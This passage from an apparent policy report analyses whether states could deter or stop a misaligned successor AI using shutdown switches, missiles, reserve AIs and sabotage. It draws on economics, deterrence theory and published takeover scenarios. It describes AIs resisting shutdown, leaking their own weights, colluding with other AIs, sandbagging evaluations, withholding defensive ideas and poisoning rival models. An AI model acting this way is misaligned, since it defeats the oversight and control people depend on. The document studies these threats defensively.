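The doubling rate is an assumption, but it has some basis. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that recent progress in AI software has been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. They think that automating AI research could plausibly shorten this to one or two months. The choice makes an enormous difference:

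| Assumed doubling time | Gap after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |

Progress would probably run into some limit before it reached the last figure. These figures also don't measure the chance of winning. An AI with 16 times the effective capability of another may do the work of many more copies of that AI, or of somewhat better copies, but it doesn't find a submarine 16 times as fast.

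Reserves also lose value in different ways. An AI that checks the successor's code for sabotage loses value quickly, because every improvement in the successor makes the job harder. A switch that cuts power to the successor's datacentres works for years, then becomes almost useless as soon as the successor has a copy running elsewhere. Missiles aimed at the same datacentres also keep their value until the successor moves or somebody builds a defence against them.

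People have the advantage in hardware for now, because AI runs on chips in datacentres that people operate. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so states could keep a lot of it from a successor. But the same machines would give an escaped AI more places to hide, so keeping them helps only if somebody monitors what runs on them.

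Sytsma also modelled what happens when a country that has fallen behind acts late. He ran a model of two economies, a leader and a follower, thousands of times with different assumptions. He took the runs in which the leader ended up with 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and had the follower step in once the gap reached five times. If the leader's technology was improving itself, even the strongest measures, such as tight controls on chips and on new infrastructure, prevented the 100-fold gap in only about 12% of cases, and delayed it by a little over a year on average in the rest. Acting earlier raised the success rate to about 25%. Without self-improvement, the same measures prevented the gap in 93% of cases.

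These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on ranges that Sytsma deliberately made wide. The model also assumes that people keep control of their AIs. But a successor that improves itself is much closer to the case in which late action failed, and the states holding reserves might not think of using them until the gap was obvious.

### Keeping the reserve up to date

The states could keep improving their reserve AIs. Developers who trail the leaders do this quite well today. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, and it puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If capability doubles every six months, an AI that stays four months behind faces an opponent about 1.6 times as capable, and the ratio doesn't grow. If the doubling time falls to two months, the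 same lag means an opponent 4 times as capable, which is still far better than the ever-growing gap the states would face if they never updated their reserves.

But a reserve AI kept nearly level with the successor is a second very capable AI, and it might be misaligned too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the successor has a 30% chance of being misaligned. If there is a second, independent AI with the same chance, the chance that both are misaligned is only 9%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 51%. The states would be better off only if an aligned AI could hold back a misaligned one of about the same strength. If the same flawed training method would misalign both AIs, the chance that both are misaligned stays at 30%, and the second AI adds no safety.

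How the states update the reserve affects which of these cases they are in. The easiest way is to have the successor update it, as the officials in *AI 2027* let Agent-5 design much of its own monitoring. Training the reserve AI on the successor's output is only a little safer. Davidson notes that companies selling access to an AI let others train their own models in this way. A misaligned successor could fill its output with material that pulled the reserve AI towards the successor's goals.

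Separate development avoids this but costs far more. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and datacentres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A second AI near the frontier would need a good part of that, and if each power insisted on its own, the powers would be back in the race the treaty was supposed to end.

As a compromise, the holders could keep the reserve AI a fixed time behind the most capable AI. If capability doubles every six months, a reserve one year behind always faces an opponent 4 times as capable, and its holders get a year to test each version before relying on it. If capability doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the reserve facing an opponent 64 times as capable. The holders would eventually have to choose between testing the reserve properly and keeping it capable enough to compete.

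The powers could also slow the successor's improvement, so that the reserves would become outdated more slowly. They would give up some of what they built it for, and inspectors would need to be able to detect any secret improvement. If the powers aren't willing to slow it, they would be wise to run their hardest tests of the successor in the first months, while switching it off would still work.

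## The case that intelligence alone does not win

Some critics doubt that a successor would become unbeatable even if the powers let it improve for years. They may think that greater intelligence doesn't bring a matching gain in power, that the defenders would improve too, or that technological leads rarely last.

### What extra intelligence buys

In his review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) also disputes Bostrom's evidence that intelligence brings power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier, in the evolution leading up to humans, and had no such effect. He also thinks Bostrom makes too much of speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can if somebody is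 willing to wait ten times as long.

Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims less than this. Humans are far from omnipotent, yet they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only an advantage of that kind. Saving time through speed is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom. Physics allows machines to think at least a million times faster than brains do. Scientists running at that speed would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years in three months.

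Bensinger has the stronger argument about speed, at least when it comes to reserves. A scientist can wait ten times as long for a result, but a navy that takes ten days to respond to a one-day attack has lost. However, the million-fold figure is only what physics permits, and a successor might fall far short of it. Bensinger also concedes in a footnote that a breakthrough might require a massive particle accelerator. In that case, the resources to build it could matter more than thinking speed, and the AI would be easier to monitor.

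Davis would put an off switch inside every such machine, where the machine can't reach it. When signalled, the switch would cut the power or set off a small grenade. He thinks this is easy because people build the machines. He would also have conventional, well-understood programs control power grids and nuclear weapons, which still looks like a sensible rule for reserves. The grenade might stop a robot, but a successor would run in many datacentres. If it also designed its own hardware, people could no longer be sure what was inside.

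### One word with three meanings

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the opening essay in a five-part series on the EA Forum, attacks the word "intelligence" itself. The writer restates Bostrom's argument as a chain of premises. One of them is that some superintelligence will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The writer thinks Bostrom makes this plausible only by switching between three meanings of intelligence, and rates how likely several of Bostrom's steps are under each:

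| Step in the argument | Intelligence as the ability to do nearly all human mental work | Intelligence as a single quantity, like IQ | Intelligence as skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

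Neither of two views of intelligence makes every step likely in the argument that a far more intelligent AI would win. If intelligence is a mixture of many skills, there may be no single thing for an AI to keep increasing through repeated self-improvement. If it is a single quantity, an AI could score very high and still be useless at hacking or at designing better AIs.

A reader on the Forum answered that an AI could improve at several things at once, so the argument doesn't need a single quantity. Recent history supports this reply, since AI companies have made their models much better at programming, mathematics and hacking over the same few years. But progress has been uneven. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compared models released over about two years. Their accuracy rose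 dramatically, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with small changes in the task, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI would have to be very reliable to get past twenty reserves without a single detected failure.

The critique is weaker against the case of a joint successor. The powers are unlikely to hand authority to an AI without broad abilities, so the first meaning applies. Under that meaning, the writer expects slow self-improvement but thinks it highly likely that the AI would have the superpowers, and a successor that stays in office for decades has time to improve slowly. Its goals needn't be absurd, either. The same reader pointed out that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have wanted terrible things.

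### Power that somebody has to grant

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

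Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger as growing capability leading to growing power, and then to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that capability will bring power and try to make the powerful AI benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep capability from bringing power. Among other measures, they suggest giving an AI only the access it needs for its task, making its actions reversible, and having simpler, more reliable AIs oversee it.

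They also doubt that an AI would understand its opponents much better than those opponents understand themselves, which was the first premise of the futility argument. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some forecasting error cannot be removed, and they believe good human forecasters are already close to that limit. They also argue that the stakes in laboratory tests of persuasion are too low. In one test, participants risked only being persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which is much less than an admiral could lose by standing down a missile submarine.

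Scott Alexander objected that humans are unlikely to have reached the maximum possible forecasting ability, because they evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that he has missed their point. Human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so better AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

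The deeper disagreement is about self-improvement. Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that every estimate of its limits becomes irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. In the keynote, Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. He now says the whole framework is correct unless a discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past, though he doesn't expect self-improvement alone to produce superintelligence.

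Clinical trials are a bad guide to how fast a hostile AI could work. They are slow partly because doctors have to establish that a treatment is safe, and an AI developing a weapon could skip that step. It would still have to build and test the weapon, and physical bottlenecks could slow that work.

*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate, deeper analysis. The AI they describe gets more responsibility only after it has behaved well in less important jobs, and people can take that responsibility back. A settlement that hands authority to a successor gives away much of the power they want people to withhold. Their essay is therefore a stronger argument against handing over so much power than for expecting the reserves to win afterwards. It is also unclear which side "people using AI" would be in this conflict, because if the best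 AI available to a government is the successor, the government would be relying on the system it was trying to check.

### When both sides get the new technology

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the defenders in the *AI 2027* scenario barely improve while the AI improves rapidly. He points out that the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters. He therefore denies that the defenders would be limited to adding more of the reserves they already have.

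He begins with the engineered diseases that kill almost everyone in the story. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut airborne transmission by a factor of four. Immediate detection of infections might cut it by another factor of three if infected people stayed at home, and strengthening the immune system in the airways might add a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures might cut transmission by a factor of 18. Epidemiologists commonly estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would have difficulty spreading. Devices that read genetic material from the environment could also detect a previously unknown virus, which PCR tests can't do because they look for known sequences.

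The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it would alone. Buterin says his defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). He thinks these threats are less suited to a sudden, clean victory.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of flaws at first. Once developers had similar tools, they could find the flaws before releasing a program, or prove mathematically that critical code does what it should. His trend line of falling bug rates is weak evidence, since it comes from a survey he requested from an AI research tool. He has a better argument based on *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking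 2,400 times as fast as humans, and if they couldn't produce secure code, Buterin would doubt that superintelligence was as powerful as the scenario assumes. This argument works only if some of those copies are trying to help the defenders.

He relies on people's own loyal AIs to protect them from persuasion. A superhuman persuader would then have to convince a person advised by an AI only slightly less capable than itself. He doesn't expect everyone to have such an AI within a few years, so he would first give them to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. For reserves, that group would include anyone who can order a shutdown or a missile launch.

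### Who would build the defences

The replies to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, are mostly about who would make the defensive technologies. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that in the scenario they would come from AIs, and that all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a defence could block a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI designing an unusual virus and then supplying filters that stop every virus except that one.

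Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought paper on outgrowing the world, thought an AI that withheld ideas might reveal its misalignment. Its developers could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the developers could train the AI to stop withholding such ideas.

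Kokotajlo was doubtful. He compared the company's staff to the public today, who don't want OpenAI to amass unaccountable power but can't agree on whether its failure to adopt a particular reform proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden replied that if everyone at the company wanted the defences, they would have much more influence over the AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusted its AI, but in his scenario the leaders trust it.

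States that keep reserves would start out distrustful, since they would otherwise have no reason to keep them, though five years of excellent advice might make them less so. But some of Buterin's defences need much less trust than others. People already make air filters and ultraviolet lamps, and can test them without the successor's help. Mathematically proved code is an intermediate case, because a small program that people can inspect can check a proof even if a suspect AI found it. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, expects a superintelligence to exploit flaws in the checker or in the people who read the result. That may be possible, but it should be harder than hiding a flaw in millions of lines of unproved code. The loyal analyst is the most doubtful defence, because somebody has to build it independently and it has to be nearly as capable as the successor.

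Kokotajlo didn't think a suitable analyst would exist. He imagined the leading companies merging with their competitors or driving them out of business. He feared that even a surviving friendly AI would lose if it was six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, although he expected making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag was fine because a takeover and the defences against it would both depend on infrastructure that takes years to build. He also saw Buterin's argument as a reason not to put all AI development into one project, which is more or less what the makers of a joint successor would do.

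Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive on time. If defensive AI naturally keeps pace with harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by chatbots? Even after Covid-19, he added, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defences. These examples show people neglecting defences they could build. States that had negotiated a treaty around the danger might do better, though the record isn't encouraging.

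Kokotajlo suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan, including one that used bioweapons. But he said that preventing a total victory in one strike was different from winning the war. France, for example, might make its power grid impossible to hack and still have to fight an army of robots and drones built in America and China.

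Finnveden suggested that a government could run its military units on AIs from different companies, but worried that the AIs might all be misaligned and share the gains among themselves. Davidson asked why they would make a deal with each other instead of with people. A single AI that sided with humans could expose the rest, and humans could back their promises with courts and laws. AIs planning a coup would be lying to everyone, so they would have little reason to trust one another. Finnveden still doubted that humans would offer enough to win over an AI that wanted a large share of all future resources. With a joint successor, there may be no other powerful AI to recruit except any that the states hold in reserve.

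### Leads that leak

Critics can also accept that a lead would be decisive while it lasted but doubt that it would last. One reason is that any given level of AI performance tends to get cheaper. If the cost fell tenfold every year, work that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years, and a state with a hundredth of the leader's budget could afford today's best performance. These are the costs of running a model, so the state would first need one that was good enough.

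One way to copy a stronger model's abilities is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Any company that sells access to its best model gives competitors a chance to try this.

Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect this to change once AI does most AI research. Progress would then depend on how good each side's AI was at research, so the leader would pull further ahead and nobody could catch up. Leaks between today's companies can't show whether they are right, because people still do much of the research.

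### A leak that nobody can use

A leak shrinks the successor's lead only if somebody else can use what gets out. Competitors can do this today because they are free to train and sell their own models. If the treaty bars rival systems and every state obeys, nobody trains on the successor's outputs, even if doing so would be easy. A state that cheated might build a much better reserve, but would have to hide it from inspectors and perhaps from the successor.

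A fall in the number of chips needed to run an AI might help the successor most of all. Suppose a copy of it needs 1,000 chips when the powers sign the treaty, and the number needed falls tenfold every year. The same copy would need 100 chips a year later and ten a year after that. Inspectors can find a datacentre, but they would struggle to find ten chips hidden in a cupboard. A shutdown mechanism that reached every large site would then miss the copies hidden elsewhere.

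Distillation also passes on only what the stronger model reveals in its outputs. Companies selling access want customers to see their models' best work, but a misaligned successor could excel at medicine and tax policy and never reveal what it had worked out about finding submarines. A reserve AI trained on its outputs would catch up mainly in areas that didn't matter for defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor see an inescapable tension between restricting AI and spreading it. Restricting advanced AI to a few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power and leaves society less resilient. Making AI widely available strengthens the defenders but could let a dangerous system loose. They favour resilience. Buterin also leans towards spreading the technology, because he thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets so far ahead that nobody else comes close to keeping up. A treaty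 that permitted one successor and no rivals would deliberately create that situation.

The powers could write an exception into the treaty, licensing a few laboratories to develop reserve AIs and giving them access to the successor's research. Leaks would then help the defenders. But every state would want a licence, which could restart the race.

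## The case that reserves need only raise the cost of attack

A reserve that could never defeat the successor might still protect people if the successor would lose more than it gained by attacking them. Many small countries live beside large ones this way. Economists and political scientists have long studied such arrangements, and a few have now applied their models to misaligned AI.

### Trade, theft and punishment

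In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and for that it needs zinc, which people own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can accept the loss or pay to punish it by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Thompson assumes at this stage that the AI isn't strong enough to evade the penalty.

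Thompson ranks the outcomes without giving figures. The numbers here are invented, but they follow that ranking:

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | 6 | 5 |
| The AI steals and people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The AI steals and people punish it | −20 | −3 |

We can solve the game by working back from the last move. Once the AI has stolen the zinc, people lose 8 by doing nothing and 3 by punishing it, so they punish it. The AI can work this out beforehand, so it expects −20 from stealing and 6 from trading. It trades, and people never have to punish it. If people would instead lose 12 by punishing the AI, they would put up with the theft, and the AI, foreseeing this, would steal. The AI's choice therefore depends on whether people would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with the theft.

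The threat can deter the AI without being certain to succeed. If the AI thinks there is a probability *q* that people will manage to punish it, stealing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. That is less than the 6 it gets from trading once *q* is above about 13%, so a reserve that would probably fail could still be enough to deter the AI. But if an unpunished theft would give the AI the whole world, and so were worth 100 to it, the AI would have to think the chance of punishment was above about 78%.

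### When people cannot punish

Thompson then drops punishment altogether, since a true superintelligence might undo or evade anything a government did to it, and looks for other restraints.

Competition between AIs can limit how much each one takes. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move some of their zinc production from one territory to another. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul *S* once, then a much smaller amount *s* each year because people have moved production away. It could instead skim a moderate amount *T* every year, leaving enough that people stay. If *δ* is how much it values a gain next year relative to the same gain now, it skims when *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* = 10, *T* = 7 and *s* = 4, it skims as long as it values next year at least half as much as this year. It never trades fairly, because it gets more by skimming.

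A joint successor would have no such rivals, so Thompson's model of a monopolist fits it better. People have nowhere to go, but if they lose everything they have no reason to keep producing. The same inequality applies, but *s* is now what the AI can take from people who have given up. A patient AI taxes people instead of taking everything. Thompson compares it to an autocrat who leaves peasants enough seed to plant next year, an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, so that they don't seek power. On this model, that training could make things worse, because an impatient AI takes everything at once.

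Thompson admits that the autocrat might be a slave-owner. It would provide food, medicine and schooling only as far as they raised output.

In the worst case, the AI has one chance to take what people have and no stake in what happens to them later. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if the goods, discounted for the wait, are worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and doing something else. If the trade is worth 6 and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the trade's value by no more than half. Thompson borrows this argument from Peter Leeson's work on people who traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

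The reserve in that case is labour that people withhold, and many states would have to withhold it together. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why. If an AI can buy the same thing from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. Twenty states selling zinc separately would therefore have much less bargaining power than if they formed a cartel.

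Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if people could not punish it, people could not leave, and it was impatient. This is a useful correction to the idea that power and misalignment are enough for disaster. But people's ability to leave and the AI's patience restrain it only while it wants something that people make. A patient AI might tax people for thirty years while it builds machines to replace them, and its patience would not protect them after that.

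### Paying to avoid a war

The weaker side does well in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project. Agent-4 expects the Americans to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. After the American government shuts it down, Agent-4 leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen start using it, and many nations put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. It also prepares biological weapons with its Chinese ally, Deep-2.

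In the story, the two AIs estimate in late November 2027 that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would not help, because America has far more computing power and its aligned AI, Elara-3, would soon be far ahead of them. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits a large American-run datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and the AIs decide that they probably can't start the war they need.

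Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal: it can do as it likes with Earth, and they get most of everything else. Although they would probably lose an open war, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 agrees partly because a war would kill a great many people. It is also cautious, like the humans it represents, and prefers a smaller share to any risk of losing everything. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are more willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

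For the first few months, governments enforce the deal by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between many of the remaining chips. Manufacturers need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, the AI that the three design to hold everyone to the deal.

The scenario is fiction, and its author writes that the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war. The author chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario also gives the destructive reserve to the AIs, and it works because their opponent cares about human life. States holding the reserve would have to threaten the AI's chips and power stations instead.

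The general reasoning still applies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, follows Fearon's standard account in arguing that wars destroy things both sides want, so rational opponents would do better to divide the stakes roughly according to their strength. Suppose the successor AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. Fighting is then worth 81% of the original total to the AI and 9% to the humans, so both sides gain from any settlement that gives the humans between 9% and 19%. If the AI were certain to win, the range would run from nothing to 10%, and the humans could still hope for a share purely because war would be destructive.

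That last figure provides the best argument for reserves that can't win, but the argument depends on the damage staying large. For this reason, Simon Goldstein limits the analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to AIs of roughly human-level power. People don't negotiate with the ants they step on, because ants can't do them much harm.

### Sabotage before the attack

States could also threaten to act before the AI does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this for competing states and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would damage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of this would deter states from trying. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on datacentres, and finally to wider hostilities.

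MAIM's name recalls nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that comparing the two has misled critics. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike.

Under a joint settlement, the powers would direct the same threat of sabotage at the AI they had built together, since there would be no rival project. They could agree in advance on a series of escalating penalties. They might first limit the successor's chips, then disconnect one site, then cut the power everywhere, and use missiles only if the switches failed. Mild penalties would make the threat more believable because imposing them would harm people less. The powers would also start with better access than any foreign saboteur, since they would know where the machines were and employ the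 people who guarded them.

The powers would need different red lines, though. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest example is a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI without human involvement. A successor allowed to improve itself would cross that line on its first day. The powers might instead forbid unregistered copies, undeclared factories and any contact with the reserves' hardware. Limits on capability would be a poor substitute. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and evaluators probably wouldn't catch it hiding its abilities, then every highly capable AI has a reason to hide them, including an aligned one that wants to go on working.

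Sabotage might not do enough damage either. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The paper's author has also taken part in exercises in which America and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and in those, sabotage slowed the projects but never stopped one. A delay might be enough if the states could use the time to defeat the successor. Otherwise, they would face a damaged successor that knew they had turned against it.

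To deter the successor, the powers would also have to let it keep something it wanted in return for behaving well. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its project just as surely by halting it as by having it sabotaged. The successor could reason in the same way. If the powers mean to replace it in five years whatever it does, shutting it down now would take away only those five years.

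### An AI with nothing to fear

Deterrence fails if the successor can disarm the reserves first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* the up-front cost. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

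(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the successor would need a prize worth 102 to justify attacking with a 50% chance of disarming the reserves. At 90% it would need about 12, and at 99% only about 2. The last few percentage points therefore matter a great deal, and they depend on whether an AI could find and disable weapons such as missile submarines.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* holds that no credible second strike exists in the race for human-level AI, because the first to build one it controls would dominate its rivals in every domain. This assumes an answer to the question this report asks. The formula is more useful if *π* isn't fixed in advance, since states could try to estimate it for each reserve they hold.

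In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence makes sense at all against a powerful rogue AI. They argue that deterrence needs an opponent that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. This seems too quick, because they also describe the AI as self-preserving, which would give it a reason to avoid having its hardware blown up. Thompson disagrees with them, arguing that even an AI with incomprehensible goals will look for the cheapest way to achieve them and so will respond to prices and penalties. Generous and colleagues argue more convincingly that threats may lose their effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, because it would still weigh the consequences of an attack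 on it but they would be small.

They also suggest preparing teams and equipment in advance, and keeping methods for detecting malicious AIs out of the data on which developers train AI. They say that leaving these methods in the data, as happens now, is like handing an adversary the war plans. States would have to strike an awkward balance, because a reserve can't deter a successor that has never heard of it. The successor needs to know that the reserve exists and roughly what it could do, without learning where it is or how to disable it.

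### An AI with nothing to gain from people

Thompson considers an AI that supplies all its own needs. It would have little reason to steal from people, but it might ruin them incidentally, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to be more careful, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to do so. But trying harder wouldn't give them anything the AI needs, so it would still be difficult to bribe.

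Mohseni combines the two kinds of leverage in one condition. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. Let *θ* be the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without them, so that 1 − *θ* measures how much it depends on them. Let *γ* be the damage they could do if talks failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI. The AI will leave them better off than before only if *x* is less than (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

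Suppose people need 10% of resources, the AI would keep 95% of its productivity without them, and they could destroy the equivalent of 8% of its output. Their leverage is 5% plus 8%, or 13%, which could be enough. Later the AI becomes four times as productive and stops needing people, while their weapons stay the same. Their leverage is then only the 2% of output they could destroy, which would be too little unless their needs had also fallen below 2% of all resources. Technology might reduce their needs somewhat, since it also lets people get more from their land and energy. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep people just because they need few resources. Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

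This is the strongest argument both for keeping destructive reserves and against relying on them. How soon the AI can manage without human labour depends on how fast it can build what it needs. Once it no longer needs that labour, the ability to do damage is the only leverage people have left, and Mohseni recommends preserving it. But that leverage loses value as the AI's economy grows. Mohseni's standard is also demanding, because it requires people to be at least as well off as before AI. Leverage of 2% might still secure a few well-stocked settlements and a promise to leave them alone.

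### Threats that would ruin their makers

In Thompson's game, people might go through with punishing the AI because doing so gets their zinc back. Many reserves can't undo the harm. If the successor has released a plague, firing missiles at its datacentres won't cure the sick, and it might cut off the power and medicine that survivors were still getting from it. Using the earlier numbers, people would lose 8 if they held their fire and 11 if they fired. A successor that understood this would expect them to hold their fire.

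The states would have a reason to shoot if it prevented something worse, such as a second plague. MIRI draws the usual distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes the attacker regret it even if it succeeds. Threats of denial tend to be more stable and less likely to escalate. For states facing a successor, they are also easier to believe, because a switch that stops an attack halfway is worth using, whereas revenge doesn't help the survivors. The states could make revenge automatic so that nobody had to choose it, but then a false alarm or a hacker could set it off.

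Using the reserve would also do more harm as people came to depend on the successor. Cutting its power in the first month might close some government offices, but after ten years it might stop hospitals, food deliveries and the electricity grid. The threat to use the reserve would therefore fade even if the reserve still worked perfectly.

The successor could exploit this by never doing anything bad enough to be worth punishing. Suppose punishing it would do people 3 units of harm. They would respond to one theft that did them 8 units of harm, but perhaps not to four thefts that did 2 units each. MIRI raises the same problem with "salami slicing" between states. A government that saw the pattern might punish the first infringement to prevent the rest, but it would have to persuade its allies that something so small justified a painful shutdown.

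Having many holders makes the threat of retaliation more credible. If each of twenty states had an independent 1% chance of striking back, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%, above the 13% that was enough in the first example. But having more states that can strike on their own also raises the risk that one does so by mistake.

### Provoking the attack

Reserves might also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma in which people fear that an AI will overpower them and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Goldstein thinks war between humans and AIs is more likely than most wars, largely because their relative strength would be changing fast. An AI that keeps growing stronger can't credibly promise to stick to today's terms. People might therefore prefer to fight before their reserves become less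 effective, and the AI might strike first because it expects this. The two sides could also disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. They may also find it hard to agree on limits such as sparing each other's cities, since an AI may not have any.

The successor's temptation to attack depends on its chance of winning at the time. Suppose it would have a 90% chance in five years if nobody shut it down first. If its chance today is 10%, it does better to wait unless it thinks shutdown is at least 89% likely. If its chance today is 50%, it does better to attack once the risk of shutdown reaches about 44%. Reserves are therefore least likely to provoke an attack while the successor is weak, and become more likely to provoke one as it catches up with them.

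The states could reduce that danger by promising to shut the successor down only for specific acts, and keeping that promise. This would reassure an AI that had done none of those things, but not one that was hiding an unregistered copy. Mohseni suggests that, while people can still halt the AI's progress, they build devices that commit it to future terms, because the AI would have more bargaining power over any device built later. Such a device has to keep binding an AI that may eventually become smart enough to get around it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the device is Consensus-1, which the AIs trust because they designed it. Many world leaders also trust it, but it eventually betrays them.

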